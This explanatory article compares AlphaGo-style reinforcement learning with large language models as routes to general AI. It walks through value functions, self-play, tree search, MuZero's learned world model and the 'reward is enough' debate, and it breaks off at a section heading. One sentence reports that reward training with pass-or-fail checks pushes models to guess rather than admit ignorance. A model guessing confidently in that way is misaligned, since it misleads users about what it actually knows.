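# AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning and large language models as routes to artificial general intelligence

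## How the two kinds of system learn

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable human. Researchers disagree about how to build it. Some take their lead from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, programs from the London company DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) that mastered board games largely by playing them. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaZero later reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi without learning from human games. Other researchers expect AGI to develop from large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and begin by learning to predict human writing. Still others want to combine the two methods.

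### Learning from reward

AlphaGo and AlphaZero used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to act in ways that earned reward. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), for example, the *agent* is the system that learns, a *state* is an arrangement of marks on the board, and an *action* is putting a mark in an empty square. The *reward* is 1 for a win and 0 for a draw or a loss. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto defines the agent's *policy* as a function that gives the probability of each possible action in each state. A beginner's policy might give every empty square the same probability.

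The reward comes only when the game ends, so it is hard to tell which earlier moves contributed to it. The *value function* addresses this with a learned estimate of how much future reward a situation will lead to. In noughts and crosses, it can be a table of the agent's current estimates of its chance of winning from each position. Positions with three of the agent's marks in a row get 1, lost and drawn positions get 0, and every other position starts at 0.5 as a guess.

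The agent then plays a great many games. Most of the time it picks the move that leads to the position with the highest value. Now and then it picks another move at random, since it can learn nothing about moves it never tries. As it plays, it nudges the value of the position it has left, V(s), towards the value of the position it has reached, V(s′):

V(s) ← V(s) + α × (V(s′) − V(s))

α sets how much each update changes a value. Suppose α is 0.1 and the agent moves from a position valued at 0.5 to a win. The value of the earlier position rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. The next time a game takes the same course, the position one step further back rises from 0.5 to 0.505. Repeated games thus spread credit for the win to earlier positions, and according to the online demonstration *Tic-Tac-Toe*, the values typically settle after several thousand games.

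An agent can receive many rewards during a longer task. The value function then estimates their total, usually giving later rewards less weight, as in r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number slightly below 1. The designers choose the reward, which defines success, while the values are the agent's own predictions of reward and can be wrong.

Go has far more positions than any table could hold, so AlphaGo and AlphaZero used neural networks instead. A network can estimate the value of a new position from its similarity to positions in the training data.

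In *self-play*, the agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. Its opponents get stronger as it does, and nobody has to supply expert games or opponents. In noughts and crosses, both sides eventually learn to play perfectly, so every game ends in a draw.

*Tree search* means trying sequences of moves in a simulator or model before choosing a move. The program plays out a move, a reply and a counter-reply, checks the value of the position at the end, and favours the first moves whose continuations turn out best. AlphaZero's form of it, Monte Carlo tree search, uses the policy to decide which continuations to explore.

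The rules of a board game provide a perfect simulator. Most of the world has no such simulator, so an agent needs a *world model*, a learned predictor of what will happen after an action, to plan ahead there.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. In *pretraining*, the training program shows the network human-written text, compares its predictions with the tokens that really came next, and adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) so that the real tokens become more probable. The quantity it tries to make small is the loss:

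loss = − average of log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.69 to the sum used to compute the average loss. At a probability of 0.01, it adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the loss much more. Although the formula doesn't measure truth or usefulness, predicting a chemistry textbook well takes some chemistry, and predicting a computer program well takes some grasp of what the program does, so a network that lowers its loss far enough picks up a good deal of what the writers knew. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the training material at billions or trillions of examples and calls the resulting network a "base model".

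A base model continues text. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. *Post-training* turns it into something useful. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes the usual pipeline as pretraining followed by supervised learning (more imitation, this time of chosen examples), training on people's preferences, and RL.

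The terms used for noughts and crosses also apply to language models, with the prompt as the state, the answer as the action and the model as the policy. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people supply the reward by judging the model's answers, sometimes with just a thumbs up or thumbs down (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). Usually a second network learns to predict those judgements, so that it can score far more answers than people could read. RL then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward is therefore an opinion, or a prediction of one. For example, a rater approves medical advice without waiting to see whether the patient gets better.

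*RL with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the opinion with an automatic check. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the standard form, in which the model earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the known correct one and 0 if it does not, and training maximises the average reward over a set of problems. For code, the check can be whether the program passes its tests. A popular method called GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25. The right answers are 0.75 above the average and become more likely, while the wrong ones are 0.25 below it and become less likely. Nobody shows the model how to reason, so the text it writes before the answer (its *chain of thought*) can change in any way that makes right answers more frequent. One side effect is that the model tends to guess,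 because a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn 0.

GRPO and similar RL methods are simpler than AlphaZero's. They use no tree search and, as *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) points out, no learned value function. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, complain that the turn to human data led the field to neglect value functions, exploration and world models.

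### Where the knowledge comes from

Developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning (RL) to train language models. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, trained its coding model Composer 1.5 with 20 times as much RL as the previous version, on the same pretrained model. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), post-training used more computing power than pretraining the base model had. Cursor says that 85% of the compute for the later Composer 2.5, which starts from an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot, went into additional training and RL. Programming is unusually easy to check, so these ratios may be higher than the industry's, but RL use is growing elsewhere too. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which helps several large developers train their models, said that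 more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on RL environments, the simulated workplaces in which models practise tasks.

Both camps therefore use RL, but they disagree about where most of an agent's knowledge and goals should come from. The compute figures do not resolve this disagreement. Composer 1.5 could already read English and write code before it received its first reward, and RLVR depends on such a head start. If a model fails a problem in all eight attempts, every attempt scores zero, none beats the average, and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Pretraining supplies a correct answer at every token, whereas a pass-or-fail reward supplies one bit for a whole attempt, which may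 run to thousands of tokens.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) measured how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and RL, by stopping pretraining at various points and using the rest for RL. When total compute was small, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining, because extra RL could not make up for a weaker starting model. As compute increased, pretraining brought diminishing returns, and the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. Commercial models are thousands of times larger, so these percentages will not carry over, but the pattern fits what companies are doing. They pretrain a model until it is good enough to succeed sometimes, then train it further with RL.

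AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and random moves, and learned everything else from its own games. DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof falls between AlphaZero and a chatbot. According to Silver and Sutton, it started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more through RL. People on different sides of the dispute tend to emphasize either the human proofs it started with or the 99.9% it generated itself.

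The two kinds of system also get their goals differently. AlphaZero's only objective was to win, and it came entirely from the reward. A language model has already learned from a vast record of what people want, praise and forbid before RL begins, so RL acts on a system that already has tendencies.

### What would count as AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" is older than either kind of system. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, who independently came up with it in 2001 as a title for a colleague's book. People have since defined it in many ways. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Murray Shanahan, a roboticist and AI researcher, defines it as a system that can *learn*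 as broad a range of tasks as a human can. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig held that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI, since breadth was what mattered.

These writers disagree partly about machines and partly because they use different standards. They differ on which tasks count, which humans to compare the system with, and whether it has to do a job or only be able to. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine definitions and proposes a scheme that separates performance from generality. *Performance* is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. *Generality* is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard.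 Level 0 is software without AI, and the levels above it are listed below with the examples the DeepMind team assigned to them in 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
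| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaZero, AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

AlphaZero has the highest possible performance score in the table but is classed as narrow because it plays only three board games. The chatbots covered a wide range of tasks but were mediocre at most of them. To reach general intelligence, a successor to AlphaZero would need a wider range of skills, while a successor to ChatGPT would need to perform better.

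Language models have advanced a long way since 2023, but unevenly. In October 2026, Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, told an audience that they were "already in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics but still fell short in common sense (NDTV, *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*). A system's general rating depends on the standard it reaches across most cognitive tasks, so excelling in one subject does little to raise it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that when a new model comes out, people declare that it is AGI, but after a month or so it starts to feel dumb.

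Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replace the scheme's two columns with a graded scale of generality. This is understandable, because the two columns would class both a program that plays three games and a program that could do all of mathematics as narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the scheme has no settled procedure for revising its levels and that the choice of benchmarks remains tied to DeepMind, which is itself trying to build AGI. DeepMind's follow-up, by Burnell and colleagues, drops the single rating and proposes testing systems on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. Each result would be plotted against those of a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education.

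Both DeepMind schemes are based on what a system can do, regardless of how it came to do it, so neither favours a route in advance. Both include the ability to learn new things, which Morris and colleagues treat as a precondition of generality. This criterion matters for language models because a standard model's weights stop changing once its developers release it.

### The three positions

The pure reinforcement learning (RL) position is that a general intelligence should learn from its own experience, without copying human data at any stage. Silver is pursuing this at his company Ineffable Intelligence, and Sutton at the new Oak Lab, the subject of Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The language-models-first position is that a pretrained model plus RL on millions of checkable tasks will reach general intelligence. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs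 learning on the job* describes this as the big labs' current bet. The combined position is that an agent should get its starting knowledge from human text and must then use AlphaZero's search, learned values and planning to go beyond it.

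## What AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero achieved, and how

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. The rules are simple, but programs played Go badly for decades. David Silver recalled on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* that programs beat the human champions at chess, draughts, backgammon and Othello during the 1990s. In 2000, the strongest Go program still lost to a nine-year-old who had given it nine free moves.

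A Go player has about 250 legal moves each turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can work through all the possibilities. Chess programs can't either, but they can stop after a number of moves and score the position with rules that strong players helped to write. Nobody knew how to write such rules for Go, where good players judge a position largely by feel. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks to learn that judgement in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. A policy picked out the few moves worth considering, and a value function estimated who was ahead without playing the game to its end.

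### AlphaGo: human games, then self-play

AlphaGo's policy network first learned to imitate human players by predicting their next moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted the human's move correctly in 57.0% of positions outside its training data, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a copy of the imitating network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It eventually won more than 80% of its games against the original network. Without looking ahead at all, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a good amateur-level program that ran 100,000 simulations before every move.

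A separate value network learned to predict the winner from a position. When trained on human games, it memorised the results and did badly on new games, because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share one result. Silver and colleagues therefore generated 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on one position from each.

During a match, AlphaGo combined these parts using tree search. It judged each position the search reached by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one very fast game played from there to the end (a *rollout*). This mixture won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of the two. The search worked better when the imitating network suggested moves than when the stronger RL network did. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas RL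 had concentrated on the single best one. However, a value network trained on the RL network's games judged positions better than one based on the imitating network.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by 5 games to 0, the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. AlphaGo ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips (GPUs) for the match. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports that this version had larger networks and ran on 48 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks. Its value network had also learned from games that the full program, including its search, played against itself.

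The match is best known for the 37th move of the second game. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that professional commentators first took the move for a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but that Move 37 changed his mind. "Surely AlphaGo is creative," he said.

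Move 37 is good evidence that self-play and search let AlphaGo go beyond its human examples, because a program that only copied people would have been unlikely to play a move that professionals took for an error. It is weaker evidence of creativity in general, because the goal and the legal moves were fixed and AlphaGo found a new way to reach that goal. Hassabis makes the same distinction, saying that true invention would mean coming up with a game as deep and elegant as Go.

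### AlphaGo Zero: no human games

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only from games against itself, with no human examples. It also dropped the rollouts and handcrafted descriptions of the position that earlier versions had used. Its only input was the placement of the stones, now and over the last few moves. A single network served as both policy and value function.

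Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero for three days, during which it played 4.9 million games against itself. It ran 1,600 simulations before each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. After three hours it chased captures greedily, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it had grasped which groups of stones would survive and how to build influence over territory. It rediscovered the standard corner sequences that professionals learn, and later dropped some of them for previously unknown variations. It was surprisingly slow to understand ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things people learn about Go.

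After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, which DeepMind had trained over several months. After 72 hours, the two played a match under the same conditions as the Lee match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0. It ran on one machine with 4 TPUs, while its opponent used 48. DeepMind (2017) credited the falling hardware needs first to better chips and then to better algorithms.

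The 100–0 score reflects changes to the network as well as the removal of human games, so it doesn't show how much the human games had been holding AlphaGo back. To separate the causes, Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same set of self-play games. They measured strength in Elo points, a scale on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Using a residual network, a design that makes very deep networks easier to train, added more than 600 points. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Both changes would also have helped a program trained on human games.

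AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison to AlphaGo Zero because it used the same kind of network and the same learning algorithm, but it started from human games and kept the handcrafted features and rollouts. In January 2017 it won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, beat Master by 89 games to 11. Learning without human games did not reduce final strength, and in an experiment with identical networks, the self-taught player overtook the one trained on human moves within a day.

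### How the training loop works

AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, uses almost the same training loop. Its network takes in a position and outputs p, a probability for every possible move, and v, an estimate of the result from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move AlphaZero runs 800 simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows a line of play, at every step taking the move with the highest score:

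score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through this move. P is the probability the network assigned to the move. The search has tried this move n times, and N is the total for all the moves available in that position. The constant c sets how much the search favours moves it has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program uses the result to update the average for every move that led there, counting what is good for one player as bad for the other.

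Suppose c is 1.5 and the search has made 100 visits from a position. The network gave move A a probability of 0.40 and move B a probability of 0.05. The search has tried A 60 times, with an average value of 0.52, and B twice, with an average value of 0.45.

A: 0.52 + 1.5 × 0.40 × 10 / 61 ≈ 0.62

B: 0.45 + 1.5 × 0.05 × 10 / 3 = 0.70

The search tries B next, although the network gave it a low probability and its results so far are worse. If B's average stays at 0.45, two more visits lower its score to about 0.60 and the search returns to A. If those visits lead to good positions, Q rises and the search keeps simulating B. The search can therefore come to favour a move that the network underrated.

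After 800 simulations, the program converts the number of visits to each move into a new set of move probabilities, π. A move that received 600 of the 800 visits gets a probability of 0.75. Visit counts are a safer guide than average value because a move can have a high average after two lucky evaluations, but it gets hundreds of visits only if its value stays high. During training, the program plays both sides, drawing each move from π, until the game ends. The result, z, is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Random noise added to the probabilities at the start of each search gives every legal move a chance of being tried.

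The training program then adjusts the network to reduce this loss, added up over positions from many games:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. It has the same form as a language model's pretraining loss, but its target comes from the program's own search instead of human-written text. The last term keeps the weights, θ, from growing large, which helps prevent memorisation. Its c is a small constant unrelated to the one in the search. The improved network then guides the next games, and the loop repeats.

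A program can improve by imitating its own moves because the search usually chooses better moves than the network does alone. Suppose the network favours a chess move that loses a knight three moves later, a loss that isn't apparent from the current position. The search follows the line to the point where the knight is gone. There, even a crude value function gives a low estimate, which lowers the average for the first move. Near the end of a game, the search needs no estimates because the rules determine who has won. The network is then trained on what the search found, so its first guess next time already avoids the bad move. The next search starts from better guesses and can use its 800 simulations on moves that are harder to judge. The results of finished games also keep correcting the value function, as they did in noughts and crosses.

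Silver and colleagues measured both halves of this process in the larger AlphaGo Zero. With search, it rated 5,185 Elo points. The network alone, playing the move it rated most probable after a single pass, reached 3,055, so search was still adding more than 2,000 points at the end of training. Yet training had made the network alone nearly as strong as the complete program that had beaten Fan Hui, which rated 3,144 with its search running on 176 GPUs.

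### AlphaZero: one algorithm for three games

AlphaGo Zero still relied on some facts about Go. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change a Go position's value, so the program's designers turned every training position into eight. Chess has no such symmetry, since pawns move only forwards. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which dropped this step, allowed for draws, and did without separate tuning of the search for each game. The researchers applied AlphaZero to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own.

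Chess was in one respect a harder test of the method, because specialised programs already played far better than any human. Stockfish, the leading program, evaluated positions using features that people had designed and tuned over many years. It examined about 60 million positions a second, compared with about 60,000 for AlphaZero. Stockfish used alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side will choose its best reply and passes the corresponding evaluation up the tree. Neural networks sometimes misjudge positions badly, and alpha-beta search can carry the worst of these errors to the top. AlphaZero's search instead averages many evaluations, so their errors tend to cancel out.

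In a first match of 100 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Some chess players complained that AlphaZero had run on a "supercomputer" and that the conditions had crippled Stockfish, as ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* recounts. A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a longer test in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, which answered most of these complaints. Each program ran on hardware suited to it, with three hours per game and 15 extra seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of openings, and it came out ahead of Stockfish even with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time.

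AlphaZero won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. It beat AlphaGo Zero without exploiting the symmetry of the Go board, which shows that this technique wasn't necessary.

The final training runs lasted about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. AlphaZero passed Stockfish at chess after four hours. The runs were this short because 5,000 TPUs generated the games while 16 newer ones trained the network. A single TPU would have needed about five years to generate the chess games. In the 2017 version of the experiment, Silver and colleagues reported 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go.

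AlphaZero arrived at the twelve most popular human chess openings without having seen them, but experts found its play unusual. It gave up pieces early for advantages that appeared much later, and in shogi it moved its king to the centre of the board, against established theory. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, was pleased that AlphaZero's dynamic style resembled his own.

Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for every game but trained a separate network for each, starting from random weights. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook treatment of these systems, a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. Only the learning method carried over between games. DeepMind acknowledged in its announcement that systems highly skilled at one task often failed when the task changed slightly.

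### MuZero: planning without the rules

AlphaZero could look ahead only because its designers had programmed in the rules of each game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) replaced the rules with a learned world model.

MuZero's network has three parts. The first converts an observation, such as a Go board or a video-game screen, into a set of numbers called an internal state. The second takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the next internal state and any immediate reward. The third gives move probabilities and a value for an internal state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board. MuZero can then search as AlphaZero does, except that the second part of its network predicts every state after the first.

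To train its model, MuZero gives it a stretch of recorded play and then the five actions that followed. At each step, MuZero compares the predicted reward with the actual reward, the predicted move probabilities with those from the search, and the predicted value with the outcome. The model only has to get right what planning uses, so its internal state doesn't need to resemble the board. Earlier world models tried to predict every pixel of the next screen and used much of their capacity on details that didn't affect the choice of action.

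MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, while using a somewhat smaller network for each evaluation. The team also trained it on 57 Atari video games, a standard test on which planning programs had done poorly. MuZero's median score across the games was 2,041%, where 100% is a human tester's score. It beat the previous best system, which did not plan, in 42 of the 57 games.

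Schrittwieser and colleagues tested MuZero's learned model in Go by giving the trained program up to ten seconds of search per move, compared with about a tenth of a second during training. It played about as well as AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules, so the model's errors did not build up enough to matter even in much larger searches. In Atari, extra search helped only a little and stopped helping at around 100 simulations, which the team tentatively attributed to a less accurate model. Planning during training mattered more. In Ms. Pac-Man, a version that learned without any search improved more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

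These experiments extended the method beyond board games, but only to a limited range of problems. MuZero's model predicts a single next state for each action, so it cannot represent chance events, and the team did not address games with hidden information, such as poker.

### How far the programs learned from scratch

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University and a long-standing critic of the idea that learning alone is enough, disputed this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He treats an agent's abilities as a function of its built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing built in, but these programs had a good deal.

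The tree search was the most important part that DeepMind's programmers built in, and no amount of self-play would have produced it. They also wrote in the rules and the layout of the board. Their networks were convolutional, so a pattern learned in one corner of the board also applies in the others. AlphaGo Zero also used the board's mirror and rotation symmetries. People who knew Go well made all these choices, and Fan Hui was one of the paper's authors.

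Marcus contrasts these programs with DeepMind's 2015 Atari player, which had no rules, no tree search and no representation beyond the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. He suspected it would have failed at Go. If he was right, the later programs succeeded partly because of what people had built into them, and they are evidence that the right built-in structure helps.

Much of this is correct, and the papers' methods sections support it. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge AlphaZero used, including perfect knowledge of the rules and a network shaped to fit the board. Marcus also complains that DeepMind put no limits on its claims for AlphaGo Zero. That paper's conclusion is indeed sweeping, but in the methods section Silver and colleagues say that the approach applies most directly to two-player games with no hidden information in which one side's gain is the other's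 loss.

The disagreement is partly about what "from scratch" should mean. AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, which Marcus does not deny, but it relied on human design, as he acknowledges any learning system must. The pure RL position requires only the absence of human examples. His objection still matters for AGI, because a design that suits board games may not suit anything else. If a method needed a new design for each kind of problem, humans would still have to do the hardest part of the work.

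MuZero came out almost two years after Marcus's paper and removed another item from the list.

| Supplied by the designers | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games to copy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Handcrafted features of the position | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rules to look ahead with | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Network suited to grids and images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
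| Tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Marcus predicted that a system able to play both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than DeepMind's programs for either. MuZero played both. It had an extra component, the world model, but it learned the model's contents, and its designers gave it less knowledge of the games than AlphaZero received. The trend in built-in knowledge since 2016 has therefore gone against his prediction.

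Marcus still has a case about built-in algorithms, since MuZero kept the tree search and the convolutional network. MuZero also does not weaken what may be his best point, that these programs are inflexible. A person who knows Go can play on a smaller board, try to lose on purpose, or say whether the position is symmetrical. Marcus doubted that DeepMind's programs could do any of this without retraining, if at all. DeepMind also trained MuZero from scratch on each game, so it could learn many games but could not use what it learned from one to understand another.

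### What the successes had in common

All four programs could look ahead reliably. AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used the rules as a perfect simulator. MuZero had no such simulator, but its games were regular enough for a network to learn what mattered about them. During training, it could always try actions in a working copy of the real game and see what they led to. The programs also chose from a limited set of actions known in advance. AlphaZero's network had 362 move outputs in Go, 4,672 in chess and 11,259 in shogi, and could assign a probability to each.

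Success was also easy to measure. A program can detect checkmate without a human judge, and an Atari game displays its score. Go took a little work, because people normally stop playing when both sides agree on who owns which parts of the board, and human scoring rules do not give a definite answer if a game stops before the boundaries are clear. For training, Silver and colleagues used Tromp-Taylor scoring, a version of the rules that lets a computer score any final position. This did not change what it means to play Go well. Winning was the only objective, so a program that became better at earning the reward also became better at the game.

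Finally, the systems could play huge numbers of games quickly, and their mistakes did no harm. A person who played ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play the 44 million that AlphaZero played in nine hours. Self-play also supplied steadily improving opponents, which few tasks outside competitive games can offer. MuZero did not need the rules to plan, but it needed experience on the same scale. Its main Atari runs used 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play at the console's normal speed. A version that learned more from old games by re-analysing them with its latest network used 200 million frames per game, which is still more than five weeks of continuous play.

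## The case for agents that learn only from experience

DeepMind's programs each mastered a few games and could do nothing else. One explanation is that they needed to learn little more than that to win a board game. On this view, an agent that had to earn reward in a world as complicated as the real one would have to learn far more, and might develop general intelligence.

### A simple goal in a rich environment

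*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) hypothesises that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". It gives the example of an agent that earns one point for every round pebble it collects. The agent first has to tell pebbles from other stones and pick them up. To collect more, it needs to understand how tides move pebbles along a beach. To collect far more, it might persuade people to help, use vehicles, quarry and shape stone, or set up a company. The agent isn't rewarded directly for learning language or geology, but both would help it collect more pebbles. Silver and colleagues therefore think the choice of reward may matter little, since very different goals require much the same abilities.

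Supporters of this approach cite Go as their main precedent. Researchers used to treat openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, and struggled to fit the solutions together. AlphaZero was rewarded only for winning, and learned all these skills as parts of a single way of playing.

The hypothesis describes what a successful reward-maximiser could do, but leaves open whether anyone can build one. Silver and colleagues also conjecture that a powerful reinforcement learner in a complex environment will in practice develop general intelligence, though they give no guarantee of how much experience it would need.

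The hypothesis is hard to deny, partly because it has so little content. If an environment can't be mastered without language, for example, then any agent that masters it must have language. The data scientist Herbert Roitblat complained in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the thesis was "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and that its defenders repeated it instead of offering specific evidence. The conjecture is more substantial, but the evidence for it is thin. That evidence consists of nature itself and of board games, Atari and robotic grasping, all three of which Silver and colleagues call far narrower than the environments animals face.

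One of the paper's main examples is a squirrel, which needs perception, memory, planning and even bluffing to satisfy its hunger. Squirrels have had to find food in a rich environment for millions of years, yet none has learned algebra, so a reward and a rich environment are evidently not sufficient for *general* intelligence. It also depends on the learner's capacity and on which abilities the learner can do without. An interviewer raised a similar point with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton replied that squirrels can do very abstract things, such as finding a way into any bird feeder, and that they differ from people only in degree.

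Silver and colleagues also argue against training only on records of intelligent behaviour, because such records mostly help with problems whose solutions they already contain. For example, a large set of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that acts for itself can try something new, see whether it works, and discover which gaps in its knowledge matter.

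### Whether one number can express a goal

All this assumes that a single number can express what the agent is meant to achieve. Sutton has long defended this assumption as the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a numerical reward.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when a reward can express a goal. They start from someone's preferences between possible courses of events, including gambles between them. Four of their conditions come from standard decision theory: the person can compare any two options; the preferences do not run in circles; mixing the same chance of a third outcome into both options does not change which is preferred; and no outcome is so good or bad that no odds could compensate for it. The fifth condition is that putting the same step in front of two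 futures may strengthen or weaken the preference between them by a fixed factor, but may not reverse it. A reward can express a goal if and only if the goal meets all five conditions.

Some reasonable goals violate one of these conditions. A parent with one sweet and two children may not mind which child gets it, yet prefer tossing a coin to handing it to either. That violates the condition about mixing, which requires a coin toss between two equally good outcomes to be exactly as good as each of them. A designer who anticipates this problem can often avoid it by including the fairness of the procedure in the description of the outcome.

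Peter Vamplew and colleagues make a more practical objection in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). They argue that an agent should keep several rewards separate instead of adding them up. Suppose a health assistant can choose between three plans:

| Plan | Fitness | Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

Many people would choose C. But if the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, C gets 4 whatever the weights are, while at least one of A and B gets 5 or more. The designer could give C the highest reward by using the lower of the two scores instead. So one number can express the preference, but only if the designer knows the form of that preference in advance. If the user later decides that sleep matters more, an agent that has learned only the combined total may have to learn again, whereas one with separate estimates can recombine them.

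These are good reasons to design rewards carefully, but they do little to weaken the claim that agents should learn from reward, which Vamplew and colleagues accept.

### The era of experience

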